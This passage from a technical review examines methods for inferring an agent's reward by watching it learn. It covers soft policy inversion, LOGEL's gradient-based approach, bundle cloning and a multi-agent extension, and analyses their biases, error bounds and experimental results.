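In a small tabular world this is enough, and longer trajectories bring the result closer to the true reward. In larger environments, Jacq and colleagues found that minimising the loss directly led to local minima where the reward generalised badly to unfamiliar states. They solved this by starting the final fit with r̂(s,a) set to the log-probability of a policy cloned from the last batch. This would already be a correct reward, up to scale, if the learner had finished learning. Otherwise it is only a guess, which the final fit is supposed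 to correct using the earlier batches.

### Random transitions

The last loss uses one sampled next state where the exact formula uses an average. When transitions are random, this biases the fit. For a given state and action, the expected squared error is

(average error)² + γ² Var[ α ρₖ(s') + fₖ(s') ],

where the average and the variance run over the possible next states. More data doesn't remove the variance term. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives the same kind of term for squared errors in the soft Bellman equation, where it goes by the name of double-sampling bias. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) treats it as a central obstacle to recovering rewards from recorded data. The earlier fit of ρₖ(s) escapes the problem, because there the sampled action affects only the target and not the function being fitted.

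With only one improvement, the bias is harmless. The variance is zero when f₁ = −αρ₁, and r̂ can then absorb everything else. With exact policies and divergences, this gives r̂ = α[ln π₂ + KL], which is the soft advantage of π₁ and therefore a correct reward up to shaping.

With several improvements, the variance term pulls r̂ towards the soft advantage of each old policy at once, and those advantages differ. If r̂ is the true reward shaped by a function g, and every fₖ is correct, the quantity inside the variance is −(Vₖ(s') + g(s')), where Vₖ is the soft value under πₖ. To remove the conflict, a single g would have to cancel the variation in every Vₖ. That is possible only if, from one policy to the next, the values of all the states an action might lead to change by the same amount. Otherwise the fit can reduce the loss by getting the shapings slightly wrong, and this error reaches r̂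 because the batches contain the state-action pairs in different proportions.

The effect can be small. Suppose that in the two-state world from the exact case, the true reward for staying in B is 1 and each action has the other action's result 20% of the time. If the observer has unlimited data and sees two soft improvements, starting from the uniform policy, every fitted reward is within 0.01 of a correctly shaped one. The effect could be larger in other worlds. *SBEED* (2017), which analyses a similar squared loss containing a log-policy term, warns of a substantial effect when the variance differs greatly between state-action pairs.

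Two independent next states from the same state and action would remove the bias, but a recorded trajectory rarely contains them. It is more practical to replace ρₖ(s') and fₖ(s') with their averages under a model of the dynamics. Kang discusses this kind of fix for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, which also fits a reward plus a shaping term to single transitions. Averaging makes the loss consistent with the Bellman equation but doesn't determine which part of the fit is reward and which is shaping.

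Jacq and colleagues' experiments don't test any of this. Their grid world is deterministic. Simulated robot tasks such as Hopper start from a random position and velocity, as the Farama Foundation's documentation describes, but the physics after that is deterministic.

### Four learners in a grid world

The first test of the full algorithm used the same grid world as the exact test. The best possible score in this grid world, counting reward and entropy bonus, is 5.68. After each of the learner's updates, the observer received 1,000 new state-action pairs. The observer always assumed that the learner used soft policy iteration with a temperature of 0.7, although the true temperature was 0.3.

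Only one of the four learners used soft policy iteration. Another used soft value iteration, which updates its value estimates without first fully evaluating the current policy. The third, a Q-learning agent, updated its Q-values from the rewards it received and chose actions by a softmax over those values. The fourth did no learning. Jacq and colleagues generated its policies by mixing the uniform policy with the optimal one in random proportions, and showed the observer the first 10 of its 15 policies. The table gives the score of each learner's best policy and the observer's score, averaged over ten runs.

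| Learner | Updates observed | Observer's score | Learner's score | Observer minus learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft policy iteration | 3 | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | +0.50 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | +1.14 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | −0.34 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | +2.19 |

The observer had the right update rule for the soft policy iteration learner, and it closed about a third of the gap between the learner and the optimum. With exact policies it had closed the whole gap, so estimating each policy from 1,000 pairs and using the wrong temperature together lowered its result by about one point.

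The Q-learning result doesn't support Jacq and colleagues' conclusion that the observer equals or outperforms the learner whatever algorithm the learner uses. The observer's mean is 0.34 lower than the learner's. If the ± figures are standard deviations over ten independent runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.37, so the shortfall could be chance, but the observer could also be worse by a full point. The experiment was too small to show that the two perform equally well.

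The good result for random improvements is also weaker evidence than it looks. Every policy in that sequence is partly made up of the optimal policy, so the optimal actions are easy to spot in the data even without a theory of learning. An obvious control would be to clone the last policy and make it less random, but the paper doesn't report this for any of the four learners.

The grid results may be difficult to reproduce because the paper's description probably omits something. The paper reports ten gradient steps for cloning each policy, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Ten such steps move each table entry by only about 0.01. If the entries started equal, the clones would stay almost uniform, and it is hard to see how the observer could then have reached these scores.

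### Simulated robots

The larger experiments used four standard simulated robots: Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Ant, a four-legged walker; and Hopper, a single leg that hops. The learner was a PPO agent that explored with 32 copies of the robot in parallel. The observer saw only one of the 32, which gave it 2,048 state-action pairs per improvement.

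The observer used the algorithm to recover a reward, then trained on that reward with PPO for 30 updates, or about 2 million steps. It started from a clone of the learner's last observed behaviour and never received the true reward, which Jacq and colleagues used only for scoring. They scaled the scores so that the first observed policy gets 0 and the last gets 1.

| Task | PPO updates observed | Observer's score |
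| --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 10 to 20 | 1.54 ± 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah | 30 to 40 | 1.40 ± 0.25 |
| Ant | 10 to 30, every fifth | 1.53 ± 0.60 |
| Hopper | 10 to 30, every fifth | −0.99 ± 0.78 |

A score of 1.54 means that the observer's improvement over the learner's first observed policy was 54% larger than the improvement the learner had made by its last observed policy. The scale does not measure how close either came to the best possible performance. On three of the four tasks, the observer did better on average than the learner, though the spread for Ant includes 1.

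These results are more impressive than the grid results because PPO is not soft policy iteration. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, whereas a soft improvement sets the policy directly to the softmax of the new Q-values. For Ant and Hopper, whose trajectories were noisier, the observer also treated five PPO updates together as one soft improvement.

But it isn't clear how much of the gain came from inverting the improvements. When neighbouring policies are similar, the KL terms are small, and the target is close to the log-probability of the action under the next policy. The starting reward is also a log-probability, and the algorithm fitted it for 3,000 gradient steps, compared with 1,000 for the final reward fit. An agent that maximises the log-probability of a noisy policy's actions tends towards that policy's most likely actions. This removes some of the random exploration,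 which could be enough by itself to beat the learner. The paper doesn't report training an observer on the starting reward alone, which would show how much the earlier batches added.

### The failure on Hopper

On Hopper, the observer began as a clone of the learner's last policy. Training on the recovered reward then made it worse than the learner's first observed policy, by about as much as the last policy was better than the first.

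Jacq and colleagues suspect absorbing states, which the agent can't leave. Hopper often falls early in training, and by default the simulator ends the episode when the robot leaves its healthy range. One can think of the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that many methods give this state a reward of zero, often implicitly. That is correct for the true reward, which stops when the episode ends, but it can be badly wrong for a recovered one.

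This happens because shaping no longer cancels. If an episode ends in state s_T after T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to f(s₀) − γᵀ f(s_T). The second term depends on when and where the episode ended, which the agent can influence. It would cancel only if the agent kept receiving the shaped reward of the absorbing state, (1 − γ) f(s_T), at every later step.

In the two-state world, all four recovered rewards were negative, although none of the true ones were. Suppose the agent can also end the episode and receive zero reward afterwards. From state A, the highest return it can get by continuing is 1 under the true reward but −0.644 under the recovered one, so with the recovered reward it would end the episode immediately. A robot whose recovered reward is negative on average has the same incentive to fall over if falling ends the episode.

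Hopper is very sensitive to this. Its true reward includes a bonus for every step it stays healthy. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with a constant positive reward at every step and no information about the task, and it reached about a third of the expert's score. A positive constant encourages an agent to keep the episode going, while a negative one encourages it to end the episode. But *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how an agent with only positive rewards may loop to collect them and never finish its task.

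Absorbing states can't be the whole explanation, though. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents and found that explicit treatment of absorbing states was crucial on tasks where episodes vary in length. Ant's episodes also end early when it falls, yet the observer scored 1.53 there. Perhaps Hopper fell much more often in the batches the observer saw, or perhaps the recovered reward had a different sign. To find out, one could mark the absorbing state explicitly, learn a reward for it, as Kostrikov and colleagues do, and repeat the Hopper experiment. Jacq and colleagues left the question to future work.

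### The comparison with expert-based methods

Jacq and colleagues compare their results with those of AIRL and Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), by Kostrikov and colleagues. Both methods train a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's own, and use its output as a reward. AIRL scored 1.01 on HalfCheetah and 0.80 on Ant. DAC scored 1.15 and 1.12 on the same tasks, and 0.99 on both Reacher and Hopper. In these comparisons, the observer of a learner scored higher on every task except Hopper.

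The numbers are not comparable because the figures for AIRL and DAC come from the original papers, where the agents being imitated were near-optimal experts. Fu and colleagues, for example, gave AIRL 50 demonstrations from a fully trained policy. A score of 1 in those papers means matching an expert, which leaves little room for a higher score. In the learner experiments, it means matching a mediocre agent whose training the researchers stopped early, which is much easier to beat. Jacq and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores differ and that the expert-based methods are designed to imitate the expert, not surpass it.

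The zero points also differ. For DAC, zero is the score of a random policy, while for the observer of a learner it is the score of the first observed policy, which had already had 10 or more updates. The AIRL figures appear to be the agent's raw score divided by the expert's, which is 1,839.8 / 1,811.2 on HalfCheetah and 1,238.6 / 1,537.9 on Ant. By that measure, a random policy scores 0.55 on HalfCheetah.

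A fair test of whether the earlier batches are worth having would run AIRL and DAC on the last batch from the same PPO learner and score every method by the true reward. Direct comparisons on shared data came later, with *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), which replaces soft policy improvement with a different model of how the learner updates.

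## Learners that follow a policy gradient

A soft improvement replaces the learner's whole policy at once. Many learning algorithms take smaller steps. They describe the policy by a list of parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and move θ a little way along the policy gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli show how to invert such steps with a method called LOGEL ("Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner").

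Ramponi and colleagues chose a gradient learner because many successful algorithms use gradients and because some evidence suggests that humans learn in a similar way. Their method differs from Jacq and colleagues' in the update rule it assumes. Neither method requires the learner to keep improving, since a gradient learner can get worse, for instance when a step is too long, and a soft improvement can be inverted even if the new policy is no better. Ramponi and colleagues nevertheless describe Jacq and colleagues' method as assuming constant improvement, and present allowing for a worse policy as an advantage of their own.

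### Inverting a gradient step

Let J(θ) be the learner's expected discounted reward, without an entropy bonus. The learner updates its parameters by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ ∇J(θₜ),

where ηₜ is the learning rate. LOGEL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of q features that the observer picks in advance, r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), so only the weights w are unknown. If ψ(θ) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy, then J(θ) = w·ψ(θ), and the gradient is ∇ψ(θ) w. The matrix ∇ψ has one row for each policy parameter and one column for each feature. Each column is the direction in which the learner would move if that feature were its entire reward.

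The observed step is therefore a mixture of q directions that the observer can compute, and the weights are the proportions of the mixture. With Δₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ and m observed steps, LOGEL minimises

Σₜ ‖ Δₜ − ηₜ ∇ψₜ w ‖².

This is ordinary least squares, with the solution

**ŵ = ( Σₜ ηₜ² ∇ψₜᵀ ∇ψₜ )⁻¹ Σₜ ηₜ ∇ψₜᵀ Δₜ.**

In the two-state world, suppose the learner always starts in A and takes one gradient step from the uniform policy with η = 1. Its parameters are the log-odds of moving in A and of staying in B. The observer considers two features, one for staying in B (the true reward) and one for moving in either state.

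| Parameter | Direction for "stay in B" | Direction for "move" | Observed step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds of moving in A | 0.094 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Log-odds of staying in B | 0.156 | −0.125 | 0.156 |

Only the weights 1 and 0 reproduce the observed step, so one step is enough to recover the reward.

A soft improvement from the same policy would have moved the log-odds in A and B to 0.25 and 1.25, the differences between the Q-values of the two actions. The gradient step multiplies each difference by the learner's discounted number of visits to the state (1.5 for A and 0.5 for B) and by the product of the two action probabilities. An observer who mistook the gradient step for a soft improvement would infer that the difference in B is 1.7 times the difference in A, when it is five times as large.

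A natural policy gradient divides out these extra factors. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) notes that soft policy iteration is the same as an entropy-regularised natural gradient step of one particular size. The ordinary gradient that LOGEL assumes keeps the factors and also depends on how the learner parameterises its policy. If the learner's parameter for B is half the log-odds, the same reward and learning rate move the log-odds in B by 0.625, four times as far as before. An observer who still assumes the original parameters would infer a reward of 3.5 for staying in B and a penalty of 0.625 for moving, although the true reward has no penalty for moving.

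### What the features settle

The closed-form solution exists only if the matrix in brackets is invertible. The matrix is not invertible if some combination of the features amounts to shaping. Shaping changes the expected return by the average of g over the starting states. This change is the same for every policy, so its gradient is zero.

This happens in the two-state world if the observer adds a third feature for being in B. Weights of −2 for staying in B, −1 for moving and 3 for being in B form a pure shaping reward. The observer can add any multiple of them to the true weights without changing any gradient step, so watching more steps doesn't help. LOGEL can return a unique reward only because the chosen features can't express a shaping reward. Ramponi and colleagues suggest penalising large weights when the matrix is nearly singular. This also gives a unique answer, but the penalty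 selects it from rewards that fit the data equally well.

### Why more steps don't remove all the error

The observer usually has to estimate ∇ψ from trajectories. This doesn't require seeing any rewards. For each feature, the estimate is the average over trajectories of

Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) Σ_{l≤t} ∇ ln π(a_l|s_l),

which credits each occurrence of the feature to all the actions taken up to that point. With n trajectories from each policy, d policy parameters and an exact record of the learner's steps, Ramponi and colleagues prove that the error in the weights is, with high probability, at most of the order

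(M/λ) · √( dq ln(2/δ) / 2n ) · ( √( ln(dq) / m ) + √(dq) ).

Here M bounds the size of the gradients, δ sets the confidence level, and λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated least-squares matrix. λ is small when two features would push the learner in nearly the same direction. More trajectories per policy shrink the whole bound, but more steps shrink only the first term in the last bracket.

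The second term is there because the noise is in the explanatory variable of the regression. Take a single feature and a single parameter, with true gradient x and an estimate that has error variance σ². The learner's step is exactly xw, but the observer regresses it on the noisy estimate. With unlimited steps of this kind, the recovered weight converges to

w · x² / (x² + σ²).

If the standard error is half the size of the gradient, the estimated weight is 80% of its true value, however many steps the observer sees. Four times as many trajectories per policy would raise it to 94%. With several features, the weights shrink more for features whose gradients are harder to estimate, so those features look less important than they are.

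Ramponi and colleagues report that this bias did not affect the recovered weights in their experiment. But they normalised the weights before comparing them, which hides any shrinkage shared by all the weights, and they tested at most ten steps.

The noise disappears in one case, when the learner estimates its gradient from a batch of trajectories and the observer has the same batch and uses the same estimator. The learner moves by exactly its estimated ∇ψ times w, and the observer can reproduce that matrix without error, even if it is a poor estimate of the true gradient. The bias comes from a mismatch between the observer's estimate and whatever the learner used.

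### Using trajectories alone

When the observer has only trajectories, LOGEL first clones a policy from each batch by maximum likelihood and treats the differences between the cloned parameters as the learner's steps. The learning rates are also unknown and may change over time. LOGEL therefore alternates between two calculations. With the learning rates fixed, it finds the weights by the formula above. With the weights fixed, it sets each learning rate to

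ηₜ = max( ε, (∇ψₜ w)·Δₜ / ‖∇ψₜ w‖² ),

where ε is a small positive constant, and repeats until the numbers settle. The minimum matters because reversing the signs of all the weights and all the learning rates would fit equally well, and the observer would then recover the opposite of the reward. The overall scale remains unknown, since doubling the weights and halving the learning rates changes nothing.

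(Fitting everything at once by maximum likelihood would be more natural, but it would mean differentiating through every step the learner took. Ramponi and colleagues consider this impractical.)

Cloning has to be very accurate because LOGEL uses the difference between two similar policies. In the two-state world, a thousand visits to A under each policy would give a standard error of about 0.09 for the change in log-odds there, which is as large as the change. At a learning rate of 0.1, the change is ten times smaller, so the observer would need a hundred times as many visits for the same relative accuracy.

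The second error bound covers this case for one step with η = 1 and a policy whose action is a linear function of state features plus Gaussian noise. The error again falls with the square root of the number of trajectories. It grows when the visited states are too alike to determine the policy parameters, or when the gradient directions of the features are hard to tell apart. The restriction to linear policies is important because different settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same policy, so the difference between two separately cloned networks may have little to do with the learner's step.

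### LOGEL against the soft inversion

The first tests used a grid with five regions worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, where reaching the last region sent the agent back to the start. When the observer knew the learner's parameters, one step was enough to recover the weights if the gradient estimate was accurate, and several steps made up for a noisy estimate.

The features marked which region the agent was in. If the regions cover the grid and episodes never end, these five features add up to a constant reward, which is a form of shaping, so the gradient steps can't determine the average of the five weights. In this grid the ambiguity would matter little because the true average is only −0.4.

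Ramponi and colleagues then hid the parameters and compared LOGEL with Jacq and colleagues' method on four learners.

| Learner | LOGEL | Soft inversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient | recovered the weights | did not recover them |
| Q-learning | recovered the weights | needed more steps |
| Soft value iteration | recovered the weights | needed more steps |
| Soft policy iteration | recovered the weights | no shortfall reported |

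Three of these learners do not follow the gradient that LOGEL assumes, so the result is good evidence that the method still works when its model of the learner is somewhat wrong, at least with five unknown weights in a small grid.

The robot experiments used Reacher and Hopper, with a PPO learner that breaks the assumptions of both methods. The observers saw updates 10 to 20, recovered a reward, and trained a new agent on it with PPO. LOGEL found a useful reward on both tasks, though agents learned slowly from its Reacher reward. The soft inversion failed on Hopper, as it had in the original experiments.

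LOGEL started with more information than Jacq and colleagues' method, which had to fit a neural network to the reward. For Hopper, LOGEL received two features, the distance moved in each step and the squared size of the action. The standard Hopper reward consists of forward progress, a penalty on the squared action and a bonus for staying healthy, so someone who knew the task had already supplied two of its three terms. Since the reward's scale is arbitrary, LOGEL only had to find the signs of the two weights and their ratio. Almost any reward that favours forward movement and modestly penalises large actions would probably teach a robot to hop.

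The features also help with early endings, because a positive weight on forward distance rewards the agent for continuing.

For Reacher, LOGEL's features were the squared action and 26 radial basis functions of the distance to the target (smooth bumps that can be combined to approximate almost any curve). It had more weights to find than on Hopper, and it did less well. This would be expected if the features accounted for much of its success on Hopper, though two tasks can't establish that.

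Features don't fully explain the soft inversion's failure on Hopper, however. The comparison included T-REX, which trains a neural network to give higher total reward to better trajectories. Later trajectories were ranked as better. T-REX failed on Reacher but recovered a good reward on Hopper, so a neural network can learn a usable Hopper reward from this kind of data. A fairer comparison would replace the network r̂(s,a) in Jacq and colleagues' final loss with w·φ(s,a), using LOGEL's features, and run both methods on the same batches.

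On Hopper, agents trained on LOGEL's reward outperformed the learner, even though the learner had the true reward. The test measures how well a reward trains an agent, not how close it is to the learner's reward.

A preliminary driving experiment allows a direct check of the weights. The learner was a simulated car entering a main road. Its policy was rule-based and had no gradient of the kind LOGEL uses. Ramponi and colleagues cloned this policy with a linear one, using the trajectories from 10 updates.

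| Feature | Recovered weight | True weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.0401 | 0.0017 |
| Jerk | 0.0174 | 0.0003 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Crash | 0.9424 | 0.9980 |

They call the two sets of weights quite similar, and crashes dominate both, but the trade-off between crashes and delay is very different. A crash is as bad as nearly 600 time steps of delay under the true weights, but only about 24 under the recovered weights. An agent trained on the recovered reward could take far more risk to save time.

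### Pooling neighbouring trajectories

A learner that updates after every trajectory gives LOGEL too little data to clone each policy. Sivakumar and colleagues instead clone one policy from each bundle of B consecutive trajectories, as described earlier, and call this bundle behaviour cloning. (Sivakumar had presented the idea earlier in a dissertation, *Adaptive Planning in Changing Policies and Environments* (2023).)

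The bound given earlier trades a data term, 4L/(BT), against drift terms. Drift does damage in two ways, because the later policies choose different actions and also visit different states. The second effect brings in the factor 1/(1−γ), since a small change in behaviour can alter all the states that follow. With the same values as before (L = 10, T = 100, γ = 0.9) and consecutive policies that differ by at most ε = 0.0001, the bound varies like this:

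| Trajectories in the bundle | Data term | Drift terms | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.014 | 0.094 |
| 11 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.068 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

The best size is close to

B* = √( L(1−γ) / (γεT) ),

where the data and drift terms balance. This gives 10.5 here, and 11 is the best whole number. A learner that changes four times more slowly allows a bundle twice as large.

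The method clones each bundle by matching the observed action frequencies in every state, starting from the network fitted to the previous bundle. It then fits a second network β(s) to the reward, so the observer doesn't have to choose features. For this step Sivakumar and colleagues assume that the learner uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η γᵗ R(sₜ₊₁) ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ).

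After each action, the learner changes its policy parameters in proportion to the next reward. An observer who sees the policy before and after the update can look for the reward that explains the change. Textbook REINFORCE instead multiplies the gradient by the discounted sum of all later rewards. Using only the next reward makes the inversion much easier. If the learner used the full sum, the same fit would recover something closer to a state's long-run value than to its reward.

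They also assume a known and sufficiently small learning rate. Using the wrong constant rate only rescales the reward, but the rate must be small, or the policies in a bundle would differ too much.

The test used a 7-by-7 grid with a reward of 20 at the goal and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. The learner produced 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps, which the observer divided into bundles of 15 trajectories. Each bundle had 225 state-action pairs, fewer than five per square on average. A policy trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 ± 0.9 under the true reward, compared with 57.5 ± 4.2 for a policy trained on the true reward. The estimates were least certain in the squares the learner rarely visited. The first 50 bundles, 15% of the data, were enough to show the rough shape of the reward.

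The observer's cloning network did not have to match the learner's exactly. The learner's network had 16 hidden units, and cloning networks with 8 or 24 worked equally well. One with 32 lowered the score to 46.9, and one with an extra layer lowered it to 52.2. The reward fit used only the last layer of each cloned network to limit the problem of equivalent weights.

These results show that the whole procedure can work in a small grid, but they don't show that bundling is the reason. The reported comparisons don't include an observer that clones each trajectory separately or one that uses LOGEL. The bound doesn't establish that bundling helped either, because the experiment used γ = 0.999. At that value, the drift term for a bundle of 15 exceeds 1, the largest possible squared error, unless consecutive policies differ by less than 0.00002. A learner that goes from choosing among three actions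 at random to nearly always choosing the best one within 5,000 trajectories must change by more than 0.0001 per trajectory on average. The bound is then above 5, so it guarantees nothing. Sivakumar and colleagues chose 15 by looking at how quickly the cloned weights changed for different bundle sizes.

### Work since then

Another line of research also assumes that the learner follows a gradient, but instead recovers the expected reward J(θ) as a function of the learner's parameters θ. In Krishnamurthy's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the observer sees the parameters and noisy gradients as they arrive. An observer who sees only the parameters but knows the learning rate can get the gradients by dividing each step by that rate, as in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin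 Dynamics* (2023).

The observer then runs its own random walk through parameter space, driven by the observed gradients and added noise. The walk spends exponentially more time where J is high, so the logarithm of how often it visits a region gives J there, up to a constant and a known scale. The observer can't choose where the learner evaluates its gradient, so it gives more weight to gradients evaluated closer to the walk's current position.

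This approach needs no reward features, and Krishnamurthy also uses it to track a reward that changes over time. But J(θ) gives a value for each whole policy in one environment, not a reward for each state and action, so an observer couldn't use it to plan after the dynamics change.

Two papers from 2026 study bandit problems, in which actions don't affect later states. *Inverse Contextual Bandits Without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) discards an initial stretch of the learner's data and fits the rest. This suits a learner that soon settles down, but it loses the early mistakes that LOGEL would use. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) tries to reconstruct the learner's changing estimates of how much worse each action is than the best one. Those estimates determine what the learner does but can be wrong about the true rewards.

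## Several agents learning at once

So far, a single agent has been learning in an environment that stays the same. When several agents learn together, the best action for each depends on what the others do, which keeps changing as they learn. Caliskan and colleagues extend the soft inversion to this case with MA-LfL (multi-agent Learning from a Learner), in which every agent both learns and observes the other learners. One of their examples is a motorway shared by self-driving cars from rival companies. Each car can see how the others drive, but can't see how their makers weigh speed against safety.

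### Soft policy iteration with several agents

The setting is a Markov game, a Markov decision process in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on everyone's actions. For any one agent, a is its action and π is its policy, while b is the actions of all the others and ν is their policies. The agents see the state and then choose their actions independently. They can observe each other's actions but not rewards, and each one maximises its own reward plus α times the entropy of its own policy.

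In each round, every agent evaluates its policy while all the policies stay fixed. The soft Q-value of an action is therefore an average over what the others might do:

Q̄(s,a) = E[ Q(s,a,b) ], with b drawn from ν.

Then all the agents update at once, each by the usual rule π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q̄₁(s,a)/α).

This update would never make an agent worse off if the others kept their old policies, but when all the agents update at once, it can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two people meet in a corridor every morning, and each walks on either the window side or the wall side. Both get a reward of 1 if they choose different sides and 0 if they choose the same side and have to stop. The temperature is 0.1, each meeting is treated separately (γ = 0), and both start by choosing the window side 60% of the time. The wall side then has a score of 0.6 and the window side 0.4, so both people shift towards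 the wall.

| Policy | Each takes the window side | They pass freely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60% | 48% |
| Second | 12% | 21% |
| Third | 99.95% | 0.1% |

If only one of them had made the first update, they would have passed freely 58% of the time.

### Why the inversion still works

While an agent evaluates its policy, the others behave like part of the environment. Averaging over their actions gives an ordinary Markov decision process with

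P̄(s'|s,a) = E[ P(s'|s,a,b) ] and r̄(s,a) = E[ r(s,a,b) ].

The agent makes an exact soft improvement in this process, so the single-agent theorem applies to it directly:

**r̄(s,a) + shaping = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ E[ KL(s') ].**

KL(s') again compares the agent's own old and new policies, and the expectation now runs over the others' actions as well as the next state. The others' behaviour after the evaluation doesn't matter, because the agent has already computed its update.

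However, the observer recovers only r̄, the reward averaged over the others' old policies. In the corridor, the observer infers from the first update that the wall side is better by 0.1 × (ln 0.881 − ln 0.119) = 0.2, which is true only against someone who takes the window side 60% of the time. From the second update, the observer infers that the window side is better by 0.76, although nobody's reward function has changed.

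### Combining several rounds

The two averages are more useful together. Let x be the advantage of the window side over the wall side when the other person is at the window, and y the same advantage when the other person is at the wall. The two updates give

0.6x + 0.4y = −0.2

0.119x + 0.881y = 0.762,

and the solution is x = −1 and y = 1, which is correct. Because the other person was learning too, the observer got a second equation.

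MA-LfL doesn't make full use of this. Like the single-agent algorithm, it clones a policy from each batch and fits one reward with a separate shaping term for each improvement. The reward r̂(s,a,b) depends on everyone's actions, but the target depends only on the state and the agent's own action. The published loss compares them at each observed combination of actions, which penalises r̂ for varying with b. In the corridor, with exact policies and equal amounts of data from before each of the two updates, the best fit has x = −0.09 and y = 0.24. Averaging r̂ over the others' cloned policies before comparing it with the target would remove this error.

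### From prediction errors to reward errors

An agent can check its estimate of another agent's reward without seeing the true one. It uses the estimate to predict the other agent's next policy, then compares the prediction with the updated policy. Caliskan and colleagues prove how accurate the reward estimate must be if the prediction is good.

The argument is easiest with a single learner. Let π₂ be the learner's actual next policy and π̂₂ the one that the observer predicts from an estimated reward r̂. Write

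e(s,a) = ln π̂₂(a|s) − ln π₂(a|s).

Both policies are softmaxes of soft Q-values for the same old policy π₁, so α e(s,a) is the difference between the two Q-values, plus a number that depends only on the state. A shaping of the true reward absorbs that number. Subtracting one soft Bellman equation from the other then cancels the entropy terms and leaves

r̂(s,a) − r_shaped(s,a) = α e(s,a) − αγ E[ e(s',a') ],

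with a' drawn from π₁. If every e is smaller than δ in size, the reward error is smaller than

**αδ(1 + γ).**

In the two-state world, where α = 1 and γ = 0.5, the learner's second policy stays in B with probability 0.777. Suppose the observer predicts 0.75 and predicts the policy in state A exactly. The predicted log-probabilities in B are then off by 0.036 for staying and 0.116 for moving, so the bound on the reward error is about 0.17. The actual errors are 0 and 0.02 for the two actions in A, 0.06 for staying in B, and 0.12 for moving out of B.

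The prediction missed both probabilities in B by the same 2.7 percentage points, but the error in log-probability is three times as large for the rarer action. If an action has a probability of 1% and the prediction is 0.5%, the log-probability is off by 0.69 and the bound rises to 1.04, which is more than the range of the true reward. The condition has to hold for every action in every state, including those the learner has nearly abandoned. Checking the condition also takes a lot of data. To measure the log-probability of the driver's left turn at the junction with a standard error of 0.1, an observer would need about 40,000 visits to the junction, or more than a century of daily trips.

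Caliskan and colleagues therefore offer a second bound, which requires only that the KL divergence from the actual policy to the predicted one is below δ in every state. This is a much easier condition, since the KL divergence gives rare actions little weight. It is only 0.002 in the example. In exchange, the bound contains the factor

|A| · exp( Δ / (α(1−γ)) ),

where |A| is the number of actions and Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest reward. The factor is 15 in the two-state world. With five actions, a reward gap of 1, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, it is about 10¹⁵.

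More seriously, the second bound covers only the reward error averaged over the learner's actions, up to some shaping. Shaping has one free number per state, and there is one average error per state, so some shaping always makes every average zero, even if the estimate gets every preference backwards. The second bound therefore guarantees nothing, so the condition on log-probabilities is the one that matters.

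The paper also bounds the prediction error in terms of the reward error. A simpler bound follows from the same equations. If r̂ is within δ of a correctly shaped reward everywhere, the soft Q-values are within δ/(1−γ), and the predicted log-probabilities are within 2δ/(α(1−γ)). Small reward errors can add up over many steps, and a low temperature magnifies them. For a reward error of 0.05, the bound on the log-probabilities is 0.2 in the two-state world, but 3.3 when α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, which allows a predicted probability to be wrong by up to a factor of 28.

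With several agents, the bounds apply to the averaged reward r̄, so a good prediction in one round may not carry over to the next. In the corridor, an observer who thinks the wall side is worth 0.2 more, whatever the other person does, predicts the first update perfectly. For the second update, this observer predicts a 12% probability of choosing the window side, but the actual probability is 99.95%.

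### The grid experiment

Caliskan and colleagues tested MA-LfL with two agents on a 3-by-3 grid. Both agents start in the top-left corner, try to reach the bottom-right corner, and return to the start when they get there. They can move in four directions or stay put. The moves are deterministic, and the observers know the dynamics. The agents learned for ten rounds using the update rule that the inversion assumes.

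In the first setting, each agent's reward rises as it gets closer to the goal and further from the other agent. In the second, one agent is rewarded for being near the other, and the other is rewarded for keeping away. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the recovered and true rewards.

| Setting | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep apart | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
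| One follows, one keeps away | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Rank correlations were similar, at 0.52 and 0.47 on average. The estimates improved quickly in the early rounds and more slowly later.

These correlations are hard to interpret because shaping changes them. In the two-state world, the exact inversion recovers a valid reward, yet its correlation with the true reward is only 0.68. An estimate with a correlation of 0.54 could therefore be better than it looks.

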